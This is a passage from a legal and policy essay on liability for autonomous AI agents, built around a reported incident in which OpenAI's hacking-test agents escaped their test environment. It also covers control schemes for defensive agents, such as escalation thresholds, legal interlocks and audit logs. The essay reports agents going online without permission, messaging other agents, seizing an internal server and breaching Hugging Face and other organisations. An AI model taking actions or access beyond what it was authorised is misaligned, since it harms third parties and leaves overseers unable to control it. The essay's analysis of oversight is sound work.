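| Around 26 May | An agent used the internet without permission and exchanged messages with other agents | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alarm, which they traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
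| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal server | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm, then evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and stopped the test |

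Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Before the intrusion, some staff knew agents were getting around their limits, but apparently nobody knew the agents would attack Hugging Face.

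The accounts differ on who discovered the intrusion. In its first statement, OpenAI credited its own security team. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. The technical report partly supports both accounts, because OpenAI's own alarm started the investigation but its staff made the connection only after Hugging Face went public.

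More incidents came to light in the autumn. By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*. In some of these incidents, agents accessed data from U.S. government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

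### Which rules depend on somebody's state of mind?

Whether any of this was unlawful depends partly on what a person knew or intended, and the main rules differ on that.

| Rule | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intent to obtain access, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent or recklessness about impairing a computer |
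| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (main hacking offences) | Intentional access without authority, or intentional damage |
| Breach notification under the GDPR and NIS2 | None about the cause; the deadline runs from when the victim becomes aware |
| Negligence | None; a court asks what a reasonable company would have foreseen and done |
| California's ban on misleading business practices | None; it is enough that the public was likely to be deceived |

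### Computer misuse offences

Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies readily to criminals who use agents. The offender must cause a computer to perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, but need not have any particular computer, program or data in mind. Someone who tells an agent to steal whatever it can find is therefore guilty even if they have never heard of the victim.

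OpenAI's case is different because its staff did not intend any unauthorised access. They wanted the agents to break into test systems that OpenAI was entitled to attack. The agents then pursued access that nobody had authorised, but an agent is not a person and cannot commit an offence. A court cannot combine the agents' aim with the engineers' actions to establish a guilty mind.

Section 3, which covers unauthorised acts that impair computers, looks more promising for a prosecutor. Recklessness can be enough, and "doing an act" includes "causing an act to be done". The law firm HSF Kramer accepts that these words may cover the use of an autonomous agent. But it points out that recklessness is enough only for the damage, and that the person must know the act is unauthorised. A hacker who knowingly breaks into a hospital's server without caring whether it crashes meets both requirements.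 An engineer who does not know that an agent is in the server fails the knowledge requirement, however careless the engineer was.

HSF Kramer was writing on the facts public by 23 July, when OpenAI seemed to have had no warning. The technical report gives a prosecutor stronger evidence, because it shows that staff who restarted the tests on 7 July had just found that agents had taken over an internal server. Recklessness under the Act need not relate to a particular computer. To convict, however, a court would have to treat knowing that an agent might escape as equivalent to knowing that it is committing an unauthorised act, and English courts have not faced that question. The prosecution would also have to show that people senior enough for their state of mind to count as the company's had that knowledge, and the people who saw the alarms may not have been senior enough.

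The American statute has a similar structure. Its offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access, so recklessness alone is not enough. Under the Justice Department's charging policy, prosecutors need evidence that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, asked several lawyers whether the statute could apply to hacks by AI agents. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, would not turn to a charge under the current statute.

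Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the incident would make them read like a confession. His comparison fairly describes the conduct, but an employee would have known that the servers belonged to someone else, and the prosecution has no such knowledge to rely on.

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents another one is "knowing". The argument is stronger for a whole testing programme than for a single test. Suppose a company has run 100,000 tests and lost control in 80 of them (the number of tests is invented). The chance of an escape in the next test is only 0.08%, so the engineer who starts it expects nothing to go wrong. But a manager who approves another 10,000 tests should expect about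 eight more escapes. The manager still doesn't know whose computer the agents will enter, or whether they will enter anyone's. This is closer to recklessness about access, which neither statute makes a crime.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to fill that gap with a bill that would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Hawley had described the plan as liability for reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. The fault would then lie in a choice that a person certainly made, such as restarting a test. Ohm would go further and make developers strictly liable, so that nobody would have to prove fault.

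No criminal charge over the intrusion has become public. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before knowing who was behind it, and the FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

### Reporting a breach

Breach notification is simpler because the duty falls on the victim and does not depend on who the intruder was. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to, among other things, the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. An organisation that controls the data must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If Hugging Face lost personal data covered by the GDPR, this duty would have applied on 16 July, when the company did not know whose agents had been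 inside its network.

Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors such as energy, transport and health, the victim of a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must say, where applicable, whether the victim suspects an unlawful or malicious act. Nobody at OpenAI acted out of malice, but a victim could not know that within 24 hours and would only have to report a suspicion.

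These rules do depend on a state of mind in one respect, because the deadline runs from when the victim becomes aware of the breach. European data protection authorities interpret awareness as a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. An unread alert probably doesn't meet that test. But a company that leaves its alerts unread for weeks may be breaking its separate duty to keep data secure, so it gains little by ignoring them. A warning from outside can also start the deadline running. When OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations, any that held personal data under the GDPR had to find out quickly whether they had a breach to report.

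The developer may also have to report the intrusion. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. HSF Kramer notes that whether an incident is "serious" depends on its consequences. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the prototype that did most of the damage was never meant for the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, is a commercial product, so the argument for exempting it is weaker.

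### Negligence and the autonomy defence

A victim can win a negligence claim without showing that anyone decided on the intrusion. The victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable company and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. In OpenAI's case, the dispute would probably centre on a human decision, made with time for thought, to resume hacking tests on 7 July, two days after staff had found an administrator-level compromise.

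Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for an employee's wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Claimants would have an easier case if companies answered for their AI agents in the same way. HSF Kramer considers this untested. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, rejects it in its 2026 statement on liability for AI harms. It reasons that AI has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a wrong for which somebody else could be vicariously liable. On that view, the claimant has to show that a person or company that built, supplied or used the system was at fault.

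The taskforce's view is probably right as English law stands, but it can leave victims without compensation. Suppose a small accountancy firm uses a well-known agent with sensible restrictions, and the agent still breaks into a client's bank. If the firm did everything a reasonable firm would do, it owes nothing in negligence. If a human bookkeeper had done the same thing in the course of the job, the firm might well have had to pay.

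Causation is a smaller problem than it seems. A free and deliberate act by another person can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the loss, but an agent isn't a person in that sense. The defendant also doesn't need to have foreseen the exact route to the harm. If it was foreseeable that escaped hacking agents would break into somebody's servers, it should not matter that nobody predicted the servers would be Hugging Face's. The defendant's better argument is that the escape itself was unforeseeable. OpenAI could have made that argument in April, but could hardly have made it after 5 July.

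Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company can therefore no longer defend itself by saying that its AI agent acted alone, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do what it did. The barred defence was never very strong, because software cannot be held responsible in anybody's place. The law's practical value is that courts will not have to consider it.

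HSF Kramer advises companies that test such models to record who may authorise weaker safeguards and how they test containment, since any later dispute is likely to depend on those records. OpenAI's technical report already contains much of what a claimant would want to know.

### Claims and investigations so far

The official response began in early August, when 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California opened its own investigation in September and then issued a subpoena. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers.

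LASST, a public interest law group, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that the company knew they were out of control. It seeks a court order to prevent further attacks. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, has cooperated with OpenAI, and there is no public sign that it has sued.

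California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. He did not charge anyone with hacking. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on connected computers, and the unfair competition claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Neither claim requires the state to prove that a person meant the agents to enter Hugging Face, and having to prove that would be the main weakness of a prosecution.

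The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would come to about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts have sometimes counted each misled user as a violation, which would produce a far larger sum. An injunction could matter more than either sum, because it could change how the company tests its models.

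OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but as a legal argument it could both help and hurt OpenAI. If other careful companies tested their models the same way, that is some evidence that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. But if the whole industry knew about the problem, it is hard to call the result unforeseeable. No court has yet ruled on either suit.

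### When a defensive tool does the damage

Few companies test hacking agents, but many let software block traffic, lock accounts or disconnect machines without human approval. This rarely raises a question of computer misuse, because the software acts on the company's own network or on a customer's network with the customer's consent. Blocking traffic from an outside address does not involve accessing the computer that sent it.

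A British company that sets its software to break into any machine that attacks it intends unauthorised access, even though it cannot know which machine that will be. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers this kind of intent. A manager who switches on an automatic counter-attack is therefore easier to convict than an engineer whose test agents escape, although the escaped agents may do far more harm.

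Most disputes about defensive tools will be over false alarms. Suppose a security supplier's software mistakes a retailer's stock update for an attack and disconnects the retailer's warehouses for a day. The retailer's claim will usually depend on its contract, which probably limits what the supplier must pay. The airline Delta's lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike shows how customers try to get around such limits. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta claimed losses of more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass. The case isn't about an autonomous decision, because people released the update, but a customer whose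 systems a tool wrongly shut down could make similar claims.

Third parties have no contract to rely on. If a bank's software wrongly cuts off a small payment company, that company may lose a week of business without any damage to its property. English negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss between strangers. The people whom automatic blocking is most likely to hurt may therefore have no claim, and the same would be true if a bank employee had blocked them by hand.

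Physical injury is easier to compensate. If a nurse can't see an allergy warning because the hospital's network has been isolated, the patient can sue in negligence. A new EU directive adds strict liability for defective products, expressly including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive protects only individuals, so it would help the patient but not the retailer.

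A court judging negligence would also have to consider the harm that the tool prevents. A hospital that turned off automatic isolation to avoid false alarms might lose all its records to an extortionist while it waited for an analyst to respond. Letting software act alone can therefore hardly be negligent in itself. A claimant would have more success challenging the settings, for instance by showing that the hospital never exempted its medication system from isolation or never tested what happens when that system goes offline. Under NIS2, the management of a covered organisation must approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures, and can be held liable for failing to do so. Directors can do this before the tool acts, but only if somebody tells them what it can switch off.

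The same shutdown may also be a reportable incident. European data protection authorities count a temporary loss of access to personal data as a possible breach and treat unavailable medical records as an obvious risk to patients. Reporting under NIS2 similarly depends on the disruption, regardless of who caused it. A hospital whose own security software mistakenly blocks access to its records may therefore have to report the incident. If a tool locks an individual out of an account, the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions could also apply.

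### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight of security tools?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and they should be aware of automation bias. Most security tools seem to fall outside this duty.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If a supplier sells the same intrusion detector to an army and a water company, only the army's use is exempt. Police use does not automatically count as national security.

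The entry on the high-risk list relevant to the water company covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act defines safety components to include those whose malfunction endangers people or property. A program that can cut off an electricity substation's control network seems to fit. However, under recital 55 of the Act's preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify.

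That probably settles the matter for an ordinary intrusion detector, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles. The word "solely" is also open to argument, because a product that detects intruders and reroutes control traffic to keep the power on does more than cybersecurity. Its maker would be unwise to rely on the recital alone.

The exclusion is odd in safety terms, because mistakenly isolating a hospital's network can hurt patients whether the software was looking for hackers or for overheating equipment. Lawmakers may have worried that requiring human oversight would slow defences that have to be fast. If so, the worry was somewhat exaggerated, because Article 14 does not require approval of each act. It requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. A tool that isolates machines within milliseconds could comply if trained staff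 could see what it had done, reverse it and switch it off.

The EU has also given makers of covered tools more time to comply. Amendments agreed on 7 May 2026 moved the start of the duties for systems on the high-risk list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, they moved it from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

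Some security software may be high-risk for an unrelated reason, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A program that scores employees by how likely they are to steal data could fall into that category, and a person would then have to be able to oversee it. The Act may therefore require human oversight of software that reports a hospital clerk for copying too many files, but not of software that can disconnect the whole hospital.

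## Can the legal judgement be made in advance and built into the system?

When a hospital exempts its medication system from automatic isolation, it makes a judgement about patient safety, perhaps months before an intrusion. Several proposals would handle necessity, proportionality and authorisation in the same way. People would make the legal judgements when they design, test and authorise the software, which would then apply them at machine speed. Records would show who had decided what.

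Margulies would give a victim state its margin of appreciation only if it carried out reconnaissance, coordination, repairs and review. Yazdinejad and colleagues, who focus mainly on electricity grids, propose bounded autonomy, escalation thresholds, auditability and cross-border coordination. CSET and the Alan Turing Institute drew up six requirements in 2023 after interviewing 23 experts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would check an agent's acts against a legal mandate before they happen.

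| Stage | Margulies | Yazdinejad and colleagues | CSET and the Turing Institute | Blycha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Reconnaissance | Bounded autonomy; agreements with neighbours | Adaptability and transferability | A mandate that a named person approves |
| While the agent runs | Coordination | Escalation thresholds | Observability, directability, security | A check on each act |
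| Afterwards | Repairs and review | Auditability; notice to affected neighbours | Auditability | A record that ties each act to a person |

### Before launch

Margulies would require states to spy on likely adversaries, because nobody can set sensible limits for an agent without knowing the networks it will enter. If monitoring software could enter a network only on a thumb drive, the state would have to send someone with the drive, where feasible. If the adversary found and removed the software, the state would have to plant a newer version. The Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree on whether sending such a person violates sovereignty, but Margulies would treat it as lawful. A defender can start with a milder measure such as a honeypot, a decoy file that exposes anyone who opens it without permission and reveals their methods.

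With that knowledge, people can set operating limits before the software runs, restricting its targets, actions, effects and duration. Yazdinejad and colleagues call a set of such limits an "autonomy envelope". It lists the actions the software may take by itself, such as isolating part of a network, and the equipment it may not alter without emergency authority. It also sets a time after which a person must renew a measure, and a safe state to fall back on if a sensor fails or the software's confidence drops.

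They count an envelope as a failure of governance if it does not specify every class of action. An engineer can probably specify them all if the agent has a fixed set of tools. But nobody can list every circumstance in which the agent might use those tools, and legality often depends on the circumstances.

CSET and the Turing Institute suggest basing a system's degree of autonomy on how complex an action is and how much harm a mistake would do. Wiping a user's computer, for example, would need more supervision than blocking an address. They point out that human defenders rarely have full authority to act without approval either.

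### While the agent runs

Limits need a rule for when the agent must stop and ask. Yazdinejad and colleagues offer one, which in simplified form reads:

time > T, or confidence < C, or risk > R, or effect on outsiders > X

If any of these conditions is met, the agent must refer the matter to a person and act with reduced authority in the meantime. The operator and its regulators set the four thresholds beforehand, so they can measure how often the agent refers matters needlessly and how often it fails to refer them when it should.

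The weakness is that only the time can be measured directly, and the agent, or software connected to it, has to estimate the rest. An agent with no data showing that a pharmacy uses a server may estimate the effect on outsiders as zero and continue.

Margulies's coordination would help with some errors of this kind. It means relying on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor, so that one can catch another's mistakes. In his example, Pacifica alters unused parts of its code so that Arcadia's agent cannot tell a government network from a civilian one. Two different methods are harder to fool, especially if one looks for tampering. He compares this with the Boeing 737 Max, whose software relied on a single sensor. In two fatal crashes, the sensor exaggerated the risk of a stall and the software pushed the nose down.

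Suppose three checks each miss 10% of unlawful acts (an invented figure). If their mistakes are independent, only one unlawful act in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. If they all rely on the same misleading log, they may miss the same acts, and close to one in ten could get through. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose spreading the checks across different mechanisms, models and organisations. Even so, if the data contains nothing about the pharmacy, adding more checks will not reveal it.

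In AULA, an organisation first registers its agent, so that an identifiable person or body answers for it. A responsible person then approves a mandate, written partly in legal language and partly in code. A "legal interlock" checks each act covered by the mandate against its terms, then allows it, denies it, forwards it to a central system for a decision, or escalates it to a person with an exact description of the proposed act. If the person approves, the interlock carries out only that act.

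The agent cannot suppress or bypass such a request. If many requests arrive at once, the system narrows the agent's authority or requires a second approver. A component that learns from the person's past decisions may restrict the agent further but never give it more authority.

For military use, the mission plan becomes part of the mandate. The interlock can be built into the weapon's hardware so it still works when the enemy jams communications. A commander and a legal officer might both have to approve certain kinds of attack.

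CSET and the Turing Institute also want operators to see enough of the agent's work to follow it ("observability") and to be able to redirect or stop it ("directability"). Someone must protect the agent itself from theft and manipulation.

### Afterwards

Yazdinejad and colleagues want records that connect each event to the data the software received, its assessment and its action. The records should identify the versions of the model and the limits, be cryptographically protected from alteration, and let an outsider reconstruct what happened. If the action might affect a neighbouring country's grid, they want the operator to notify its counterpart there through a channel the two have already agreed.

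Repairs matter most for bystanders. If Arcadia's response to Pacifica disables software in Ruritania, Margulies would require Arcadia to supply a patch where feasible. He would then count less of the harm against Arcadia, but still some. He concedes that this is his least practicable precaution and the furthest from existing law. The United States, for instance, may be wary of sharing software patches with Russia or China. Margulies thinks a new organisation like the ICRC could act as an intermediary, but accepts that sharing may still be impracticable. He suggests that a state might earn its margin with the other three precautions alone.

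His reviews would go further than an investigation into a soldier's alleged war crime, where investigators need not ask whether the army should stop using soldiers. After a serious failure by an agent, reviewers might have to ask whether the state should use such agents at all. The reviewers should be independent of the chain of command and have access to civilian engineers. To find out why the agent acted as it did, they could change its inputs and see which changes alter its decision. The state would then have to act on their findings.

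### Legal review of software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires one form of advance judgement. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, an online guide from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), explains that this review begins early in development and covers all international law that binds the state.

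The bar for passing a legal review is low. Margulies notes that a weapon passes if the state can find some lawful use for it. Malware that could lawfully disable an air-defence computer would pass, even though an operator could also release it into a hospital. A review is more useful when it attaches conditions. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a review can restrict an autonomous weapon where the weapon cannot predictably and reliably comply with the law. They also warn that state practice is limited and no standard method exists. In 2025 the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* announced a forthcoming guide to good practice, which Sanders and Copeland both helped to develop.

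Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities*, identifies two pressing questions for cyber tools: when a capability counts as "new", and how to include the law of targeting in the legal review. Both are harder to answer for software that keeps changing. Blycha and colleagues argue that retraining or learning in the field should trigger a new review, because the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers examined. Taken literally, this would require an hourly review of an agent that rewrites its attack code every hour.

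A more workable approach would be to review a range of permitted changes and treat a system changed beyond that range as a new weapon. AULA could automate part of this by recording the reviewed state of the system and withdrawing the agent's authority after an unauthorised learning update. But instructions can change an agent's conduct more than retraining does. An unaltered agent might be told to disable one named server one day and to disrupt an enemy's whole fuel supply the next. A useful review would therefore have to cover how broad the instructions may be, as well as the software.

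Many cyber tools are not subject to the duty of legal review. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Borgesano (2025) explain that the duty applies to cyber weapons capable of harm and destruction, but not to tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict. Software built for civilian purposes needs a review when a state acquires it for use in a conflict. A peacetime program that disables attacking servers would not need one. In a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Haataja recommends that states guard against unintended effects even when no review is required, and use such tools responsibly where the law is uncertain.

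### A sample authorisation

An invented example shows what advance judgement might look like on paper. In peacetime, a defence ministry wants an agent to protect the network its bases use to order food, fuel and medicine.

| Term | What the ministry writes |
|---|---|
| Responsible person | The head of network defence signs, after a lawyer and a supply officer have commented |
| Permitted systems | The 600 devices on the attached list, all of which the ministry owns |
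| Permitted actions | Isolate a device, lock an account, block traffic to or from the network; use the least disruptive measure likely to work |
| Forbidden actions | Delete data; enter or alter any system that is not on the list |
| Maximum effects | No more than 20 devices and 50 accounts out of use at once |
| Duration | Each measure ends after four hours unless a person renews it; the authorisation ends after 30 days, or sooner if the model or its tools change |
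| Events that require a person | The intrusion involves another organisation's system; the agent's confidence falls below 90%; a measure would exceed the maximum effects |
| If nobody answers | The agent may go on blocking traffic but may take no other new measure |
| Records during operation | What the agent detected, considered and did; the version of the model and of these terms; who approved or renewed what |
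| Record before launch | A signed note of the harms the officers considered, the alternatives they rejected and the assumptions they made |

In a routine intrusion, a clerk's laptop begins sending files to an unfamiliar address at two in the morning, and the agent isolates the laptop and locks the clerk's account. The officers had this kind of case in mind when they wrote the terms, and the worst likely result of a mistake is that the clerk cannot work for a few hours. But the isolation ends at six unless somebody renews it. The time limit therefore keeps a person involved only if the ministry has someone on duty overnight, and without that person the infected laptop would reconnect.

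The following week, an intruder attacks from a commercial server on which the ministry rents space. The server also handles orders for 200 pharmacies. The agent could stop the attack by exploiting a flaw to shut the server down, but the terms forbid that. Instead, it blocks traffic between the server and the ministry and calls the duty officer. The bases cannot order medicine that night, but the pharmacies work as usual. The officer phones the hosting company, which moves the pharmacies to another machine and deals with the intruder.

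A ban on touching other people's systems protects the pharmacies even if nobody knows about them, whereas the threshold for effects on outsiders works only if the agent's estimate is right. But with the ban, the ministry gives up a measure that would sometimes be lawful and effective.

The unforeseen case is a flood. The army lends its ordering system to the rescue services, and 30 volunteers log in overnight from unfamiliar places to order large amounts of fuel. The agent classifies this as the use of stolen accounts, with 97% confidence. It locks all 30 accounts, which is within its limit of 50. No other organisation's system is involved, so the agent does not have to refer the decision to a person. The rescue boats wait two hours for fuel.

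The agent complied with every term. The officers had assumed that each account belonged to someone on the ministry's staff but had not written this in their note, because no alternative occurred to them. They could add a clause that requires the agent to ask whenever the situation seems unusual. A current model might well connect the strange orders with news of the flood. AULA allows for something similar, a "semantic evaluator" that compares a proposed act with a standard written in ordinary language. But either safeguard would again depend on the machine's judgement. The agent might also wake the duty officer so often that the officer stops reading its questions carefully.

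The legal questions in the flood case are fairly manageable. The agent acted only inside the ministry's network, so the rules on force and sovereignty do not apply. In a negligence claim, the main issue would be whether a reasonable ministry would have foreseen the loan of the system. It probably would have if the army lends the system out every spring.

### Can anyone write proportionality down?

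Proportionality in attack depends on context that nobody can list beforehand. Blycha and colleagues compare judging in advance to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades happen later but are still the investor's decisions. The comparison works because the investor has reduced the decision to a price. The invented limit of 25 disabled civilian systems showed the problem with a commander trying to reduce civilian harm to a number in the same way.

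They accept much of this, including that a matter the mandate omits stays unregulated. One of their examples is an agent that runs an online business, keeps within its price ceiling and deals only with approved customers, but still misleads them. For war, they leave the judgements of distinction (telling military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

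A more modest reply is to let the amount of human control depend on the context, which negotiators in Geneva call "context-appropriate" control. On an isolated military network with known equipment, well-chosen limits might be enough. On a network that soldiers share with hospitals, a person might have to approve each act, or the commander might have to do without the agent. CSET and the Turing Institute add that a defender can sometimes slow the network down, or switch to manual operation, so that people can keep up.

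This is the best of the replies, but somebody has to classify the context, and the flood changed it overnight. The authorisation should therefore list changes that suspend it, such as a ceasefire, a civil emergency or a new user on a shared server, and specify who must tell the agent about them.

### Do tests predict behaviour against an opponent?

Suppose the ministry runs 1,000 simulated intrusions and the agent never exceeds its limits. By a standard statistical rule, the ministry can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. This estimate holds only if real intrusions resemble the simulated ones, and intruders have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

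In 2023 CSET and the Turing Institute found that defensive agents trained by trial and error in small simulations often struggled when an attacker changed tactics or the simulated network changed slightly. They wrote that "perfect test coverage is impossible". Today's agents are far more versatile, as the espionage campaign of 2025 showed. But that versatility also makes them harder to predict, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from their test environment.

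The usual answer is to enforce the limits outside the agent, so that engineers can test the barrier without predicting everything the agent might try. AULA does this, as does any ministry that gives its agent no password for outside systems. This is sound engineering, but the barrier is also software, and a capable agent may find a flaw in it. Blycha and colleagues say their claims to prevent certain failures are design claims that still need a formal specification and an explicit account of the threats.

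### What can a log prove?

A perfect log of the flood would show that the agent locked 30 accounts, why it rated them as stolen and which terms allowed it to act. It would not show that anyone had weighed the interests of people waiting for a boat. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA does not prevent careless approvals, but only records them and who gave them. They say the law disciplines the signatories of any document in the same way.

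An officer who signs an approval without assessing the expected harm is still responsible for the decision, just as people who sign a contract without reading it are usually bound by it. But signing does not fulfil a duty to assess expected harm, because that duty requires an actual assessment.

The signed note in the ministry's authorisation is meant to fill this gap by recording what people considered before the launch. Officers could copy it from the last operation, so a reviewer would look for details that fit only this network and could question each signatory separately. Margulies's method of changing the inputs does not help here, because it explains why the agent acted as it did, not what its commanders thought.

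### Which duties suit advance judgement?

Advance judgement works well for duties that concern preparation. Before an attack, planners can verify known targets, choose a less harmful tool and set a time limit. A company can show reasonable care by testing its software and restricting what it may switch off. A warrant can cover a class of targets that software can recognise reliably. Even proportionality in attack can be judged in advance if the targets are known and the effects are stable, as they largely were for the destructive part of Stuxnet.

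Making the legal judgement in advance works badly when the decisive fact appears later or outside the network. In March, officers cannot know who will be behind an intrusion in June, whether force will be the only way to stop it, or what advantage disabling a particular server will bring. The news that should end a countermeasure may come in a diplomatic note that the agent never sees. An automatic stop after 24 hours limits the damage, but if the note arrives after the first hour, the countermeasure could still run unlawfully for the remaining 23.

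### Trials and official adoption

There is little evidence yet on whether any of these schemes prevents unlawful acts. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to compare the harm agents cause under AULA and under ordinary controls, but had no results to report in November 2026. Yazdinejad and colleagues tried their principles only on the constructed substation case. CSET and the Turing Institute found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use in 2023.

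Governments have adopted parts of this approach. According to Blycha and colleagues, Australia's defence department requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI. Staff must document every delegation of authority, and the relationship between the system's inputs and outputs must be traceable. The officer chooses the form of human control, so the policy does not require anyone to approve each act. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. In November, Blycha and colleagues could find no public sign that the Pentagon had done so.
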